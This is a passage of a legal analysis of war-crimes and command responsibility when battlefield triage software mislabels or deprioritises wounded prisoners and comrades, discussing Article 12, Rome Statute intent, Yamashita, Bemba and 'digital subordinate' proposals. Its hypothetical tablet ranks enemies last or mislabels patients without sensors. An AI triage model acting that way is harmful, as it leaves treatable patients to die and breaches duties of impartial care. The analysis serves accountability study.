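Urgency is a poor guide to priority when treatment won't help, although "urgent medical reasons" could be read strictly to mean treating the worst wounded first. That reading would put many expectant patients at the top of the list, and the ICRC itself gives the gravity of a wound as a reason for priority. But a medic who used all the blood on one dying man would leave others to die who could have lived. The World Medical Association, to which the ICRC looks for professional standards, takes the same view of triage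 in disasters.

Labelling a casualty "expectant" does not always justify leaving him untreated. If a medic gives a treatable prisoner that label because he is a prisoner, the medical reason is false. A valid medical reason also stops applying once supplies arrive that could save the casualty, so it does not justify failing to go back to him.

### Can an army put its own soldiers first?

Some ethicists doubt that armies triage on medical grounds alone, or that they should. Gross, in *Caring for Compatriots*, argues that military necessity sometimes overrides medical necessity on the battlefield. According to *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war*, the rules of mass-casualty triage oblige medics to return their own soldiers to battle before they treat more severely wounded people, including enemy soldiers.

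This argument is somewhat persuasive as a description of what armies do. A unit that is about to lose its position may need every soldier who can fight, and if it is overrun, its patients may die too.

The argument that Article 12 allows a military exception to its rule on priority of treatment is weak. The article's last paragraph requires an army that has to abandon its wounded to the enemy to leave medical staff with them "as far as military considerations permit". The drafters therefore knew how to write a military exception, and they didn't put one in the sentence on priority. The ICRC's commentary on common Article 3 similarly gives, as an example of a violation, a rule that lightly wounded fighters be treated before people in urgent need.

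An army can sometimes reach a similar result lawfully. If a medic spends 30 seconds bandaging a soldier who can then carry stretchers, the medic still has a medical reason, because the other casualties benefit.

The American and British trust experiments described earlier both measured how far participants favoured their own side. A working tool that copied a medic's preference for comrades would match that medic's decisions most closely in the cases where Article 12 forbids that preference.

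### Why a breach of duty is not yet a crime

An army that treats its own lightly wounded before a dying prisoner puts its state in breach of the convention. To convict an individual, a prosecutor needs a specific offence. The convention's list of "grave breaches", the violations that states must prosecute, does not include treating people in the wrong order. It does include three offences that can fit the death of an untreated prisoner. Article 8 of the Rome Statute repeats all three for wars between states:

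| Offence | Result the prosecution must prove | How it could apply to an untreated prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful killing | The accused caused the prisoner's death | He bleeds to death from a wound that a tourniquet would have closed |
| Inhuman treatment | Severe physical or mental pain or suffering | He survives, but a medic with morphine to spare leaves him in agony |
| Wilfully causing great suffering or serious injury | Great suffering, or serious injury to body or health | He survives, but loses a leg that prompt care would have saved |

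The prosecution must also prove that the victim was someone the conventions protect, that the accused knew the facts that gave the victim this protection, and that the conduct was connected with an armed conflict. In a civil war, the closest offences are murder and cruel treatment. The ICRC's commentary notes that international judges have treated wilful killing and murder as the same, apart from who the victim is.

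Leaving a casualty untreated is an omission, and the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions. The delegations that negotiated the treaty could not agree on one, according to a footnote in a legal commentary reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, which supports war-crimes prosecutions. Michael Cottier, who wrote that part of the commentary, thought that withholding medical care from a wounded enemy could still be a crime if the accused intended death or injury. Judges could infer that intent if death was the foreseeable result.

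In 2009, a pre-trial chamber of the International Criminal Court said that a person can commit murder by omission as well as by action, when it confirmed charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former Congolese vice-president. According to the ICRC's commentary, it can be murder to let people under one's responsibility die for lack of medical care when one could have provided it.

That last condition protects most medics. A medic who is holding pressure on another casualty's artery cannot also treat the prisoner. This argument helps the person who sets the software's weighting less, because changing a setting is an act rather than an omission.

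### Does the accused have to mean the death?

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless the law provides otherwise. Someone intends a death if they mean to cause it, or if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A medic who is free to help a prisoner with an open artery but leaves him untreated can therefore intend his death without wanting it. The medic need only know that the prisoner will bleed to death and that a tourniquet would stop the bleeding.

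Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness can amount to wilful killing, which depends on what "wilful" means. The medic would be reckless, for example, if they only suspected that the prisoner's label was wrong and thought the prisoner might live with treatment, but left him without checking.

The broader reading dates back to at least 1987, when the ICRC, in its commentary on the additional protocols, took "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. In the Čelebići case in 1998, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also did not require intent to kill, holding that wilful killing covers someone who intends to inflict serious injury "in reckless disregard of human life". Supporters argue that the Rome Statute's drafters kept the established meaning of "wilful" when they copied the word from the Geneva Conventions, so Article 30's default mental requirement,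 which applies "unless otherwise provided", does not govern this crime.

The International Criminal Court has mostly rejected recklessness as sufficient. Judges accepted a form of it in an early decision in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader. The judges in the Bemba decision rejected it, partly because the treaty's negotiators had considered including recklessness in Article 30 and left it out. In 2014 the court's appeals chamber, ruling in Lubanga's case, required "virtual certainty" that the consequence would follow. These rulings did not concern wilful killing, so the meaning of "wilful" is still open to argument. However, the court's list of the elements of each crime gives no special mental element for causing the death, so Article 30 applies. The statute also requires judges to resolve ambiguity in a definition in favour of the accused. The court is therefore more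 likely to adopt the narrower reading.

Even the tribunal's wider test might not cover the medic who suspects an error. The tribunal was thinking of people who beat or shot their victims and clearly meant to hurt them. A medic who leaves a casualty untreated because software has classified him as dying may have no wish to injure him.

Negligence is not enough on either reading, because a negligent person has not noticed the risk. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) observe that many international crimes require more than recklessness or negligence. They discuss software that recommends targets, and suggest that when an operator trusts a wrong recommendation, the main question is often whether that was a reasonable mistake of fact. The same question arises for a medic who follows wrong advice from a triage tablet, although for most war crimes even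 an unreasonable mistake can be a defence if it was sincere.

### American and British war-crimes statutes

The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, but the court can claim jurisdiction over an American for a crime committed in a member state. American governments have long disputed this.

American courts can try war crimes under the War Crimes Act of 1996. It applies if the victim or the offender is American, and since 2023 it has also applied to anyone found in the United States. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, or death if the victim dies. For wars between states, the act refers to the grave breaches in the Geneva Conventions, so a court would have to decide whether "wilful" includes recklessness. For civil wars, the act has its own definition of murder, which generally requires an intentional killing. Courts have had little opportunity to interpret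 the act. Prosecutors first brought charges under it in December 2023, when they charged four Russian-affiliated soldiers with torturing an American in Ukraine.

An American medic would probably be court-martialled for an offence under the Uniform Code of Military Justice rather than for a war crime. Guidance in the Manual for Courts-Martial recommends charging service members with offences under the code, such as murder or manslaughter, rather than with violations of the law of war. The prosecutor then doesn't have to prove that the conduct was connected with an armed conflict. Carelessness can also be punished, as dereliction of duty or negligent homicide.

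The International Criminal Court Act 2001 makes the war crimes in the Rome Statute offences under English law, with the same requirement of intent and knowledge. The Geneva Conventions Act 1957 adds a grave breach from Article 11 of Additional Protocol I, which is a wilful and unjustified omission that seriously endangers the health of someone in the power of the opposing side. Under that rule, a British medic who deliberately leaves a prisoner untreated could be guilty even if someone else saves the prisoner's life.

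### Can a comrade be the victim of a war crime?

Article 12 protects the wounded of every side and requires care from whichever side has them in its power. Its wording therefore covers a soldier whom his own army has collected, as well as a prisoner, even though war-crimes law mainly protects people from the enemy. The ICRC notes in its commentary that Article 12 is not limited to people in enemy hands, and argues that armies also owe their own members humane treatment under common Article 3.

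The most important ruling came in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel commander charged over the rape and sexual slavery of child soldiers by members of his own force. In 2017 the International Criminal Court's appeals chamber held that such acts can be war crimes even when the victims belong to the same armed force as the offenders.

*Requirement to provide medical care to one's own forces*, a post on the ICRC's law blog that does not represent the organisation's position, applies the ruling to medical care. The judges also observed that grave breaches of the First Geneva Convention can include crimes against wounded soldiers by their own side. The post notes that even some of the ruling's harshest critics did not dispute this. The post concludes that failing to treat one's own wounded could "conceivably" amount to wilfully causing great suffering.

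The comrade in the invented case could therefore be the victim of a war crime, but only if someone left him untreated with the necessary intent. A faulty sensor is not evidence of that intent. The case for prosecution would be much stronger against a commander who ordered medics to leave a wounded man untreated because the man had reported misconduct. Article 11 of Additional Protocol I would not support a prosecution, because its grave breach covers only people in the power of a side other than their own.

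### Deaths from neglect that courts have punished

Courts have convicted people, including doctors, of war crimes for neglecting those in their care. The best-known cases concern institutions where people suffered or died over weeks or months.

In May 1944, German officials opened a home at Velpke, in northern Germany, for the babies of Polish women who had been brought to work there. They took the babies from their mothers so the women could keep working. The home was a metal hut without running water, and the matron, Valentina Bilien, had no training in looking after infants. More than 80 babies died within about seven months.

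A British military court in Brunswick tried the case in March and April 1946 on a charge of killing by "wilful neglect". It sentenced to death Heinrich Gerike, the local Nazi party leader, and Georg Hessling, an official who had helped run the scheme. Bilien received 15 years in prison, and a doctor, Richard Demmerich, received ten. Later that year another British court sentenced Hans Körbel, the Volkswagen factory's doctor, to death over the deaths of several hundred workers' babies in a home at Rühen.

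The Velpke case is good authority that neglect can be a war crime and that a doctor can commit it. The organisers received the harshest sentences. But British military courts of the time did not give reasoned judgments, so nobody can say exactly what the court thought "wilful" meant. The case also differs from triage because the defendants had months to see that babies kept dying, while a medic with three casualties may have only seconds to decide whom to treat.

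The Čelebići judgment does contain detailed reasons. In 1992 Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Bosnian Serbs in a camp in the village of Čelebići. Guards killed and tortured detainees, and the camp lacked adequate food, water and medical care. Its infirmary had very few supplies and two doctors, both detainees. The tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić, the camp's commander, of crimes including wilfully causing great suffering through these conditions. It held him responsible for the conditions both directly and as a superior. After appeals, his sentence for all his crimes was nine years.

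The defence had pointed to shortages in the surrounding area, but the tribunal refused to lower the minimum standard for that reason. This can be reconciled with the ICRC's view that the duty of care depends on resources, because an army that can't keep detainees alive can release them or move them elsewhere. A medic who comes across three casualties at a roadside has no similar option, and all three have an equal claim to the medic's care.

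The prisoner in the invented case falls between the two situations. He is in custody, so his captors cannot disclaim responsibility for his survival. But he is also a fresh battlefield casualty, so the first-aid standard applies until he reaches better care. None of these judgments establishes how a court should treat a single triage decision made in a few minutes.

### Who is responsible if the software ranks the enemy last?

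Suppose the invented case takes place in a war between states. The prisoner is bleeding from an artery in the leg, the other two casualties are soldiers with broken arms, and the medic has a tourniquet. On medical grounds the prisoner comes first. The tablet's setting puts him last, and he dies while the medic splints the soldiers' arms.

*The person who chose the setting* might be a staff officer, a medical officer or an engineer at the developer. The setting has no medical purpose, so whoever chose it can't rely on the rules of triage. Even if they wanted to save their own troops and had nothing against prisoners, that motive is no defence if they knew that prisoners would die as a result.

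Whether they knew depends partly on how widely the army uses the tablets. Let *p* be the chance that the setting causes a given prisoner's death, and *n* the number of wounded prisoners the tablets rank. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one such death is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, that chance is about 64% for 20 prisoners and more than 99% for 100. A person who configures tablets for a whole army can therefore be virtually certain of causing a death, even though the risk to any one prisoner is small.

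A prosecutor would argue that this statistical knowledge satisfies Article 30, since someone who plants a bomb in a crowded station doesn't need to know which people it will kill. The defence would answer that each death also depended on a medic who was free to ignore the tablet's advice. No court has ruled on such knowledge in a case about medical care.

The Rome Statute covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if that person is innocent. The court has required proof that the person behind the crime controlled whether it happened, which is easier to show if the medic had orders not to override the tablet. A person who helps someone else commit a crime can also be liable, but only if they act for the purpose of making the crime easier. An engineer who added the feature because a customer asked for it might lack that purpose.

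A commander who knows the tablet is set to rank wounded enemies last, and orders medics to follow it, has effectively ordered them to leave those enemies until last. Ordering a war crime is itself a basis for conviction, so the prosecutor would not need the separate rules that make superiors liable for failing to control subordinates. Those rules matter more if the commander learned of the setting after the tablets went out and did nothing.

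A medic who sees that a prisoner is bleeding, knows he was ranked last because he is an enemy, and splints a broken arm instead is in the worst legal position of anyone at the scene. The medic knows that bleeding from an open artery can kill and has the means to stop it. An order would probably not be a defence, because most people would recognise that leaving a man to bleed to death for being an enemy is unlawful.

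This would change if one of the soldiers also had a severed artery. The medic would have to leave somebody untreated, and treating the soldier could be a reasonable medical decision even though the tablet recommended it for an unlawful reason. A prosecutor has to show that the medic left the prisoner untreated for that unlawful reason, or at least without a medical reason. The best evidence might be the medic's own words or a record of how the medic treated other prisoners.

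*The medic who did not know.* A medic who thinks the ranking reflects the casualties' wounds does not intend to leave a treatable man to die. Failing to notice the bleeding may be negligent and could lead to a court-martial for dereliction, but it isn't a war crime. A medic who has noticed that prisoners always appear at the bottom of the list, suspects the reason and avoids asking may be reckless. Whether a war-crimes charge was possible would then depend on whether "wilful" includes recklessness, which is disputed. A medic who sees the bleeding artery and does nothing faces greater legal risk, whatever they believed about the software, because they can see what will happen.

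### What if nobody chose the bias?

Software can also rank prisoners last by accident. Suppose the developer trained the tablet's program on casualties wearing chest sensors, and prisoners arrive without them. If the program treats a missing signal as a sign of dying, it will keep labelling treatable prisoners as expectant, even though nobody wrote a rule about the enemy.

In *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) explain that bias in military software is often unintentional and can come from training data that over-represents or under-represents certain groups. They write about choosing targets, where lawyers disagree on whether the ban on adverse distinction applies. But they consider it well established that the ban protects people in a side's power, which includes a prisoner waiting for treatment.

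A state could breach its duties to prisoners by using triage software that nobody meant to be unfair, even if no individual commits a war crime. In its commentary on common Article 3, the ICRC treats "seemingly neutral measures" as adverse distinction if they harm some protected people more than others, and it expects armies to consider such effects when they adopt general policies. A rule that every patient without a sensor goes last could count as adverse distinction.

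Once people read a report of the problem, they know about it. The table uses the example of an official with the authority to change or withdraw the software, since someone without that authority may only be able to pass the report on.

| What the official knows and does | Likely degree of fault | Is a war crime possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Has no sign of a problem, because nobody tested the software on people without sensors | Negligence at most | No |
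| Hears a medic complain that prisoners always come last, sees that this may be true, and ignores it | Recklessness | Only if recklessness counts as wilful |
| Reads test results showing that treatable prisoners receive expectant labels, and leaves the software in use without a warning | Recklessness, or knowledge if deaths are virtually certain | Yes, if the official knew that prisoners would die as a result |
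| Reads the same results, and tells medics to examine every prisoner and ignore the label until a fix is ready | Probably none | No |

An official may have good reason to delay withdrawing the software if it helps medics find hidden bleeding, because removing it could cause more deaths than the fault does. But that does not justify failing to warn medics, since a warning takes minutes to send and lets them keep using the tablet for casualties the fault does not affect. Bruun and Bo think that eliminating every bias is nearly impossible, so a court should not infer bad intent merely because some bias remained. They also argue that reducing the risks of bias may be a legal duty, and they recommend several layers of checking so that users can spot and correct biased output.

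An official might also avoid opening the report. Article 30 requires actual awareness, so "should have known" is not enough for a direct conviction. But judges can infer awareness from the circumstances, and an official who received three emails headed "prisoners wrongly marked expectant" would struggle to claim ignorance convincingly.

An official who understands that the fault might kill someone, but not that it will, is the hardest to convict. Scharf and Bazzy want courts to adapt the rules on accessories to cover people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. This could cover an official who left the fault in place after a credible complaint. But it would also make it easier to convict people for risks they hoped would never materialise, and the International Criminal Court would have to move away from requiring virtual certainty.

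## When does a commander answer for the death?

A commander can answer for a casualty's death in three ways. The commander may have ordered something unlawful, such as a triage rule that leaves prisoners until last. The commander may have failed to prevent or punish a subordinate's war crime, which is called command responsibility. Or the commander may have been derelict in issuing the tablet, setting it up, training medics to use it or supervising them. Command responsibility seldom fits a death that follows bad triage advice, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Dereliction fits more of these deaths but carries far lighter penalties.

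### Ordering an unlawful triage rule

A commander who orders a war crime is responsible for their own act. The ICRC's 2021 factsheet *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* distinguishes this from command responsibility, which concerns a failure to act.

The commander's liability depends much on what the order says. An order to leave wounded prisoners until medics have treated every friendly soldier breaches the First Geneva Convention on its face, but an order to treat casualties in the tablet's sequence does not, because a sequence based on medical need is lawful. To show that the order to use the tablet's sequence was a war crime, a prosecutor would have to prove that the commander knew what it would lead to, perhaps from a test report in which the tablet marked treatable prisoners as expectant. A sincere belief that the tablet works would defeat the charge, even if the belief was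 careless.

The medic's innocence does not protect a commander who gives such an order knowingly, although under command responsibility it usually would.

### What command responsibility requires

The modern rule appears in two treaties, with different wording. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I sets out when superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach, and Article 87 lists commanders' duties. The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies the version in Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*.

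| Element | Additional Protocol I, Articles 86 and 87 | Rome Statute, Article 28 (military commanders) |
|---|---|---|
| What the subordinate did | Breached the Geneva Conventions or the protocol | Committed a crime that the court can try |
| Relationship | Superior and subordinate | Effective command and control, or effective authority and control |
| What the commander knew | Knew of the breach, or had information that should have led them to conclude that it was happening or going to happen | Knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing crimes or about to |
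| What the commander failed to do | Take all feasible measures to prevent or repress the breach | Take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or refer them to the authorities |
| Causation | Not mentioned | The crimes occurred "as a result of" the commander's failure to control the forces properly |
| Kind of responsibility | Criminal or disciplinary | Criminal |

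Effective control means a real ability to prevent and punish crimes. A formal title is neither necessary nor sufficient. The ICRC uses "commander" for everyone from strategic leaders down to non-commissioned members with a few subordinates, so a senior medic who leads three others could count as a commander.

Judges have distinguished between the two tests of knowledge, although the ICRC treats them as versions of the same idea. In 2001, on appeal in the Čelebići case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that commanders are not guilty merely because they failed to look for information; something must have put them on notice. In 2009, ICC judges read "should have known" more strictly, as requiring commanders to make an effort to find out. The difference could decide a case in which nobody had told the commander anything because the unit had no system for reporting problems.

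Causation is also unsettled. The ICRC notes that the earlier tribunals did not require a direct causal link between the commander's inaction and the crime. Article 28 appears to require some link, but failing to punish a medic after a death cannot have caused that death. The judges who sent Jean-Pierre Bemba's case to trial in 2009 therefore applied the requirement only to the duty to prevent crimes, and thought it was met if the commander's failure had increased the risk of the crimes. They added that leaving crimes unpunished can make later ones more likely.

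Section 65 of the International Criminal Court Act 2001 incorporates Article 28 into English law. The Uniform Code of Military Justice has no equivalent for American commanders. When a court-martial tried Captain Ernest Medina in 1971 over his company's massacre of villagers at My Lai, the judge told the panel that it could convict him only if he had actually known what his men were doing. The panel acquitted him. Congress has since adopted a "should have known" standard for military commissions, but those try foreign enemies.

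### What Yamashita and Bemba settled

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines until he surrendered in September 1945. An American military commission heard 286 witnesses describe atrocities against civilians and prisoners of war, and sentenced him to hang. The charge was that he had failed to control his troops, not that he had ordered the atrocities, and his lawyers argued that such a failure did not violate the law of war.

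In *In re Yamashita* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that commanders have a duty to take whatever appropriate measures are within their power to stop their troops from violating the law of war. The ICRC's extract, *United States, In re Yamashita*, shows that the court drew this "affirmative duty" from several treaties, including the 1929 convention on the wounded and sick. That convention required commanders-in-chief to arrange the details of carrying it out, so commanders' duties to the wounded have been part of the doctrine of command responsibility from the beginning. Article 45 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 contains a similar provision.

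The court did not weigh the evidence against Yamashita or decide what a commander has to know. Justice Rutledge objected to this in a dissent, excerpted on PHDN, a French history website. He could not tell whether the commission had convicted Yamashita of knowingly letting his troops commit crimes or only of negligently failing to discover them. The army hanged Yamashita within weeks of the ruling. The treaties later supplied tests of knowledge, but Rutledge's worry about punishing negligence has come up again in the debate over AI.

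Bemba's case shows in more detail what a commander has to do. In October 2002 he sent his militia, the MLC, into the Central African Republic to support its president, and some of his men murdered, raped and pillaged. Bemba stayed mostly in Congo. He set up inquiries, held a court-martial and wrote to a United Nations representative, but the trial judges found these measures inadequate. They convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

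In June 2018 the appeals chamber of the ICC (2018) acquitted him by three votes to two. According to the ICC, the trial judges had convicted him of acts outside the charges and had made serious errors in assessing the measures he took. The majority held that:

- commanders are not to blame for failing to do what they had no power to do;
- they do not have to take every conceivable measure, and may choose the one that disrupts operations least if they can reasonably expect it to work;
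- judges must identify the specific steps that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken, without relying on hindsight;
- a flawed inquiry counts against a commander only if the flaws were serious, the commander knew about them, and the commander had both the practical means and the authority to fix them.

The majority also thought that the trial judges had made too little allowance for the difficulty of investigating crimes in a foreign country. That allowance would help a commander far from the scene who has to find out why a medic left a prisoner to bleed, but it would help less if the commander could have corrected every tablet in the force with one software update.

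These rules concern crimes by troops, but their reasoning fits any accusation that a commander did too little. A prosecutor would have to name a measure that was available at the time and that a careful commander would have taken. It would not be enough to list everything that might have saved the comrade, such as recalling all the tablets or sending a doctor on every patrol.

### Why the doctrine usually does not apply

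The main obstacle to using command responsibility for the comrade's death is a short argument:

1. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate.
2. The tablet is not a subordinate.
3. A medic who was at most negligent has committed no war crime.

If all three statements are true, there is no crime for which the commander could answer.

*A subordinate must have committed a crime.* Article 28 refers to crimes "committed by forces", and the Case Matrix Network lists an underlying crime among the elements. In 2008 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted Naser Orić, a Bosnian Muslim commander, of responsibility for the murder and mistreatment of Serb detainees at Srebrenica. One reason was that the trial judges had identified only one subordinate and had never found him criminally responsible.

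Additional Protocol I is a little wider, because it covers breaches as well as crimes and allows disciplinary punishment. If medics following a tablet's advice treat lightly wounded comrades before a dying prisoner, their commander could face discipline for letting the breach continue, even if none of them intended a death. But the commander would not normally answer under the Protocol for a comrade's death caused by an honest triage mistake under pressure, since such a mistake is not usually a breach.

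A commander could also be responsible for a crime committed by a subordinate other than the medic, such as a technician in the unit who knowingly set the software to leave prisoners until last. An engineer working for the developer in another country would rarely be under the commander's effective control.

*The tablet as a subordinate.* Under current law, a tablet cannot count as a subordinate for whose crimes a commander must answer. A commander can prevent harm by switching it off, but nobody can punish it. It also cannot commit a crime. The ICC tries only human beings, and the crimes it tries require a state of mind that software does not have in any sense that criminal law recognises.

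*The negligent medic.* This part is the most likely to fail on particular facts, because a medic who knowingly leaves a treatable prisoner to bleed to death may be guilty of more than negligence. If the commander had heard that medics were doing this and did nothing, command responsibility would apply in the ordinary way, and the tablet would matter only as part of the explanation. A medic who only suspects that a label is wrong is a harder case because of the dispute over recklessness.

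The argument therefore applies to the case of the faulty sensor, whether or not a warning sign was visible. The medic's negligence might be an offence under military law, but under *Billig* the commander does not become guilty of it by being in charge. Even if a prosecutor found a war crime, the ICC would be unlikely to take up a single death, since it exists for the most serious cases.

### Should the law treat software as a subordinate?

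Scharf and Bazzy want courts to change the second statement in that argument. They propose treating AI systems that advise on military decisions as "digital subordinates" of the people who use and oversee them. Commanders have to train their troops, intervene to prevent violations and discipline offenders, and Scharf and Bazzy adapt each duty to software. Training becomes careful design, testing and correction of errors. Intervention becomes monitoring the system, with the ability to override or halt it. Discipline falls on the humans responsible, because the software has no agency.

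They would also widen the meaning of "commander" to include developers, procurement officers and operators, because each controls part of what the software does. Any of them could be criminally liable for a violation they should have known about. Their examples are mainly Israel's targeting systems in Gaza, and they do not discuss medicine. If a court applied the idea to triage, others could be liable even if the medic was innocent. An approving official who should have known about the sensor fault could answer for the tablet's wrong label much as a captain answers for a soldier's crime.

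The proposal is attractive because the official and the commander may have had weeks to read a test report, while the medic had seconds to read a screen. A "should have known" test would also remove the advantage an official gains by never opening the report.

Scharf and Bazzy reject the harsher alternative of strict liability, which would convict people without proof of fault. They note that this would require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute. They believe judges could adopt their proposal by interpreting existing law flexibly.

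It is doubtful that Article 28 extends to a digital subordinate, because it covers crimes by "forces" and the statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. Scharf and Bazzy make the analogy harder to defend when they say that these systems are not sentient and do not make decisions autonomously. If so, it is difficult to see what crime the digital subordinate has committed.

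A deeper objection is that the proposal would punish negligence as a war crime. The proposal's defenders can reply that Article 28 already does so, because a commander who should have known of a massacre can be guilty without having known. But that commander negligently failed to stop people who meant to do wrong, and the gravity of their crimes justifies the label. The ICRC notes that the earlier tribunals measured a commander's responsibility in proportion to the subordinates' offences. When a death results from a faulty chest sensor, there may be no such offence. The medic wanted to save lives, the official wanted to equip medics, and the engineer made a poor choice about missing data. Calling the result a war crime would put a careless official in the same category as people who starve prisoners.

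Scharf and Bazzy's proposal on accessory liability would treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator". It relies on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 for helping to arm fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro. But the rule applied to Katanga requires a group of people with a common criminal purpose, and he knew what the attackers intended. A medic following triage advice in good faith has no criminal purpose for anyone to assist.

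### The commander's own dereliction

Ordinary military law can punish a careless commander for dereliction of duty even if nobody else committed a crime, because the offense concerns the commander's own duty. In the United States, simple negligence is enough.

The prosecutor does have to identify the duty. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), cites US Navy Regulations, under which a captain is responsible for the ship even while asleep in her cabin. This kind of responsibility allows the Navy to remove her from command, as it did with captains after the 2017 ship collisions, but a court-martial needs to know what she should have done differently. For a commander whose medics use triage software, the possible failures fall under four decisions.

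Most unit commanders who issue triage tablets cannot test the software and are entitled to assume that the people who approved it did so properly. That assumption stops being reasonable once a commander learns of a serious fault. Filler warns that competition with capable adversaries may lead forces to field AI before they fully understand its limits. A commander under that pressure can still ask what those limits are, and can withhold the tablets from a patrol if nobody knows.

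Whoever configures the system chooses how low the chance of survival must be before the screen shows "expectant", and what it shows when a sensor drops out. A commander who changes a clinical setting without asking a medical officer has taken on a decision they are not trained to make.

*Training medics.* According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders*, commanders must make sure their troops know their obligations under the law of war. Medics therefore need to know that an expectant prisoner is still a patient, whatever the screen shows. They also need to practise dealing with a loose sensor before they encounter one in the field. If a commander cancels that training to save half a day, a prosecutor can use the record of that decision as evidence.

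Few written standards cover how commanders should supervise the use of algorithmic triage advice. According to a 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for commanders who act on AI recommendations. The article is about air strikes with a 90-second window for approval, but several of its suggestions would work for triage. These are to consider a fresh legal review when a developer updates, retrains or replaces the model, to flag advice from a recently updated model or from suspect data, and to record which model gave the advice, its confidence level and what checks people made. Until an order or regulation requires similar steps, a commander who takes none of them may be unwise without being derelict in their duty.

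### Line commanders, medical commanders and triage policy

A medic works under two chains of authority. A line commander leads a fighting unit, such as an infantry company, and decides where the medic goes, what equipment the medic carries and which orders apply. The medical officer who supervises the medic is usually an adviser to the line commander. Some medical officers also command medical units, such as field hospitals, and then hold both kinds of authority.

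Triage policy normally comes from the medical side. For American forces, a committee of specialists writes the TCCC guidelines, the services teach them, and a unit's medical officer turns them into local protocols. Deciding which wounds make a casualty expectant is a clinical matter, but a line commander may legitimately decide that no helicopter will fly on a given night, and that can make expectant some casualties who would otherwise have been urgent.

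The order against overrides comes from a line commander but controls a clinical judgement, so a court would want to know what the medical officer said about it. If the officer recommended the ban after studying the tablet's results, the commander can argue that relying on expert advice was reasonable, and the officer's own conduct comes into question. If the officer warned in writing that the ban was dangerous, the commander is in serious difficulty. A commander who never asked is between the two, probably nearer to the one who ignored a warning.

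The medical officer can still bear command responsibility without formal command. An officer who can stop a medic from treating patients and report the medic for punishment has much of the practical ability that effective control requires. A civilian superior, such as the head of a procurement office, falls under a separate and more lenient test in the Rome Statute. The prosecutor must prove that the superior either knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

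### What puts a commander on notice

A commander has to be on notice of the right thing. A report that chest sensors come loose is a warning that patients may die by mistake. It is relevant to dereliction, but it does not suggest that medics are committing crimes. A report that medics walk past bleeding prisoners does suggest crimes, and is relevant to command responsibility as well. With that in mind, the likeliest warnings about a triage tool are:

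- *Failed tests.* A test in which the tablet marked treatable patients expectant is the clearest warning, provided that someone told the commander about it. A summary that reports only average accuracy may hide the fault.
- *Reported errors.* One complaint from a tired medic may prove little. Three similar complaints from different patrols call for an inquiry.
- *Frequent overrides.* These may mean that the tablet is often wrong, or that medics distrust a good tablet. A commander cannot know which until somebody checks what happened to the patients.
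- *No overrides at all.* If tests suggest that 5% of expectant labels are wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that 60 such labels are all correct is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If medics have accepted all 60, they have probably accepted some mistakes.
- *Use outside the approved population.* Developers may have tested the tablet on healthy young soldiers, while the unit uses it on children, elderly civilians or prisoners without sensors. Filler observes that a system can work exactly as designed and still mislead people when conditions no longer match its training data.
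- *A software update.* Old test results may say little about a new model.

None of these proves negligence by itself. A commander who receives a complaint, asks the medical officer to investigate and acts on a reassuring answer has probably done enough, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. The Bemba majority's view of flawed inquiries supports this, unless the commander knew the investigation was poor and could have improved it.

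### The order that forbade overrides

If a triage algorithm is set to rank enemy wounded last, a commander who knowingly orders medics to follow that setting is responsible for the order. A commander who discovers the setting later and leaves it in place can be liable under command responsibility if a subordinate knowingly let a prisoner die because of it.

In the ordered reliance variant, the commander wanted to save lives and believed the tablet would help. The order is therefore not a war crime, unless the commander knew it would lead medics to abandon treatable casualties. Command responsibility is no easier to establish, because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a medic who obeys while other casualties need help has not committed one.

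That leaves the commander's own negligence. The ban may have been sensible. If, for example, 80 of every 100 overrides in trials had left patients worse off, a careful commander could decide that medics should get a second opinion before rejecting the tablet's advice. The ban's weakness is that it made no exception for when the radio is silent. Units that face drones often stay off the air on purpose, so losing contact with the medical officer was foreseeable. An exception would have left the ban in force the rest of the time, which makes it the kind of specific, undisruptive measure that a prosecutor needs to identify.

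Even so, convicting the commander would be difficult. The prosecutor would have to identify a more specific duty than the general obligation to look after one's troops. The best candidate is the service's own rule that medics must reassess expectant casualties, because the commander's order interfered with it. A charge of causing the death would also be hard to prove because the comrade had a 30% chance of dying anyway. A reprimand or removal from command is more likely than a trial, at least for the first death.

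If the commander learns how the comrade died but leaves the order unchanged, and another casualty dies beside a silent radio, the commander can no longer claim that the danger was hard to foresee. Disregarding a known danger of that kind could amount to culpable negligence, the fault required for involuntary manslaughter.

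## Does machine advice leave a death for which nobody is responsible?

If a tablet gives a wounded soldier the wrong triage label, with no sign of the error, and he dies, the medic who followed it has probably done nothing wrong. It may also be that nobody forbade overrides or ignored a test report. Some philosophers would see a responsibility gap in such a case.

The argument for responsibility gaps comes from writing about learning machines and autonomous weapons, and it is weaker for triage. In most versions of the comrade's death, either someone was at fault or the death was a familiar kind of accident. But there may still be no offence that fits anyone's share of the fault, and no explanation of why the tablet marked him expectant.

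### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about learning machines in general, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons. Put together, their reasoning runs:

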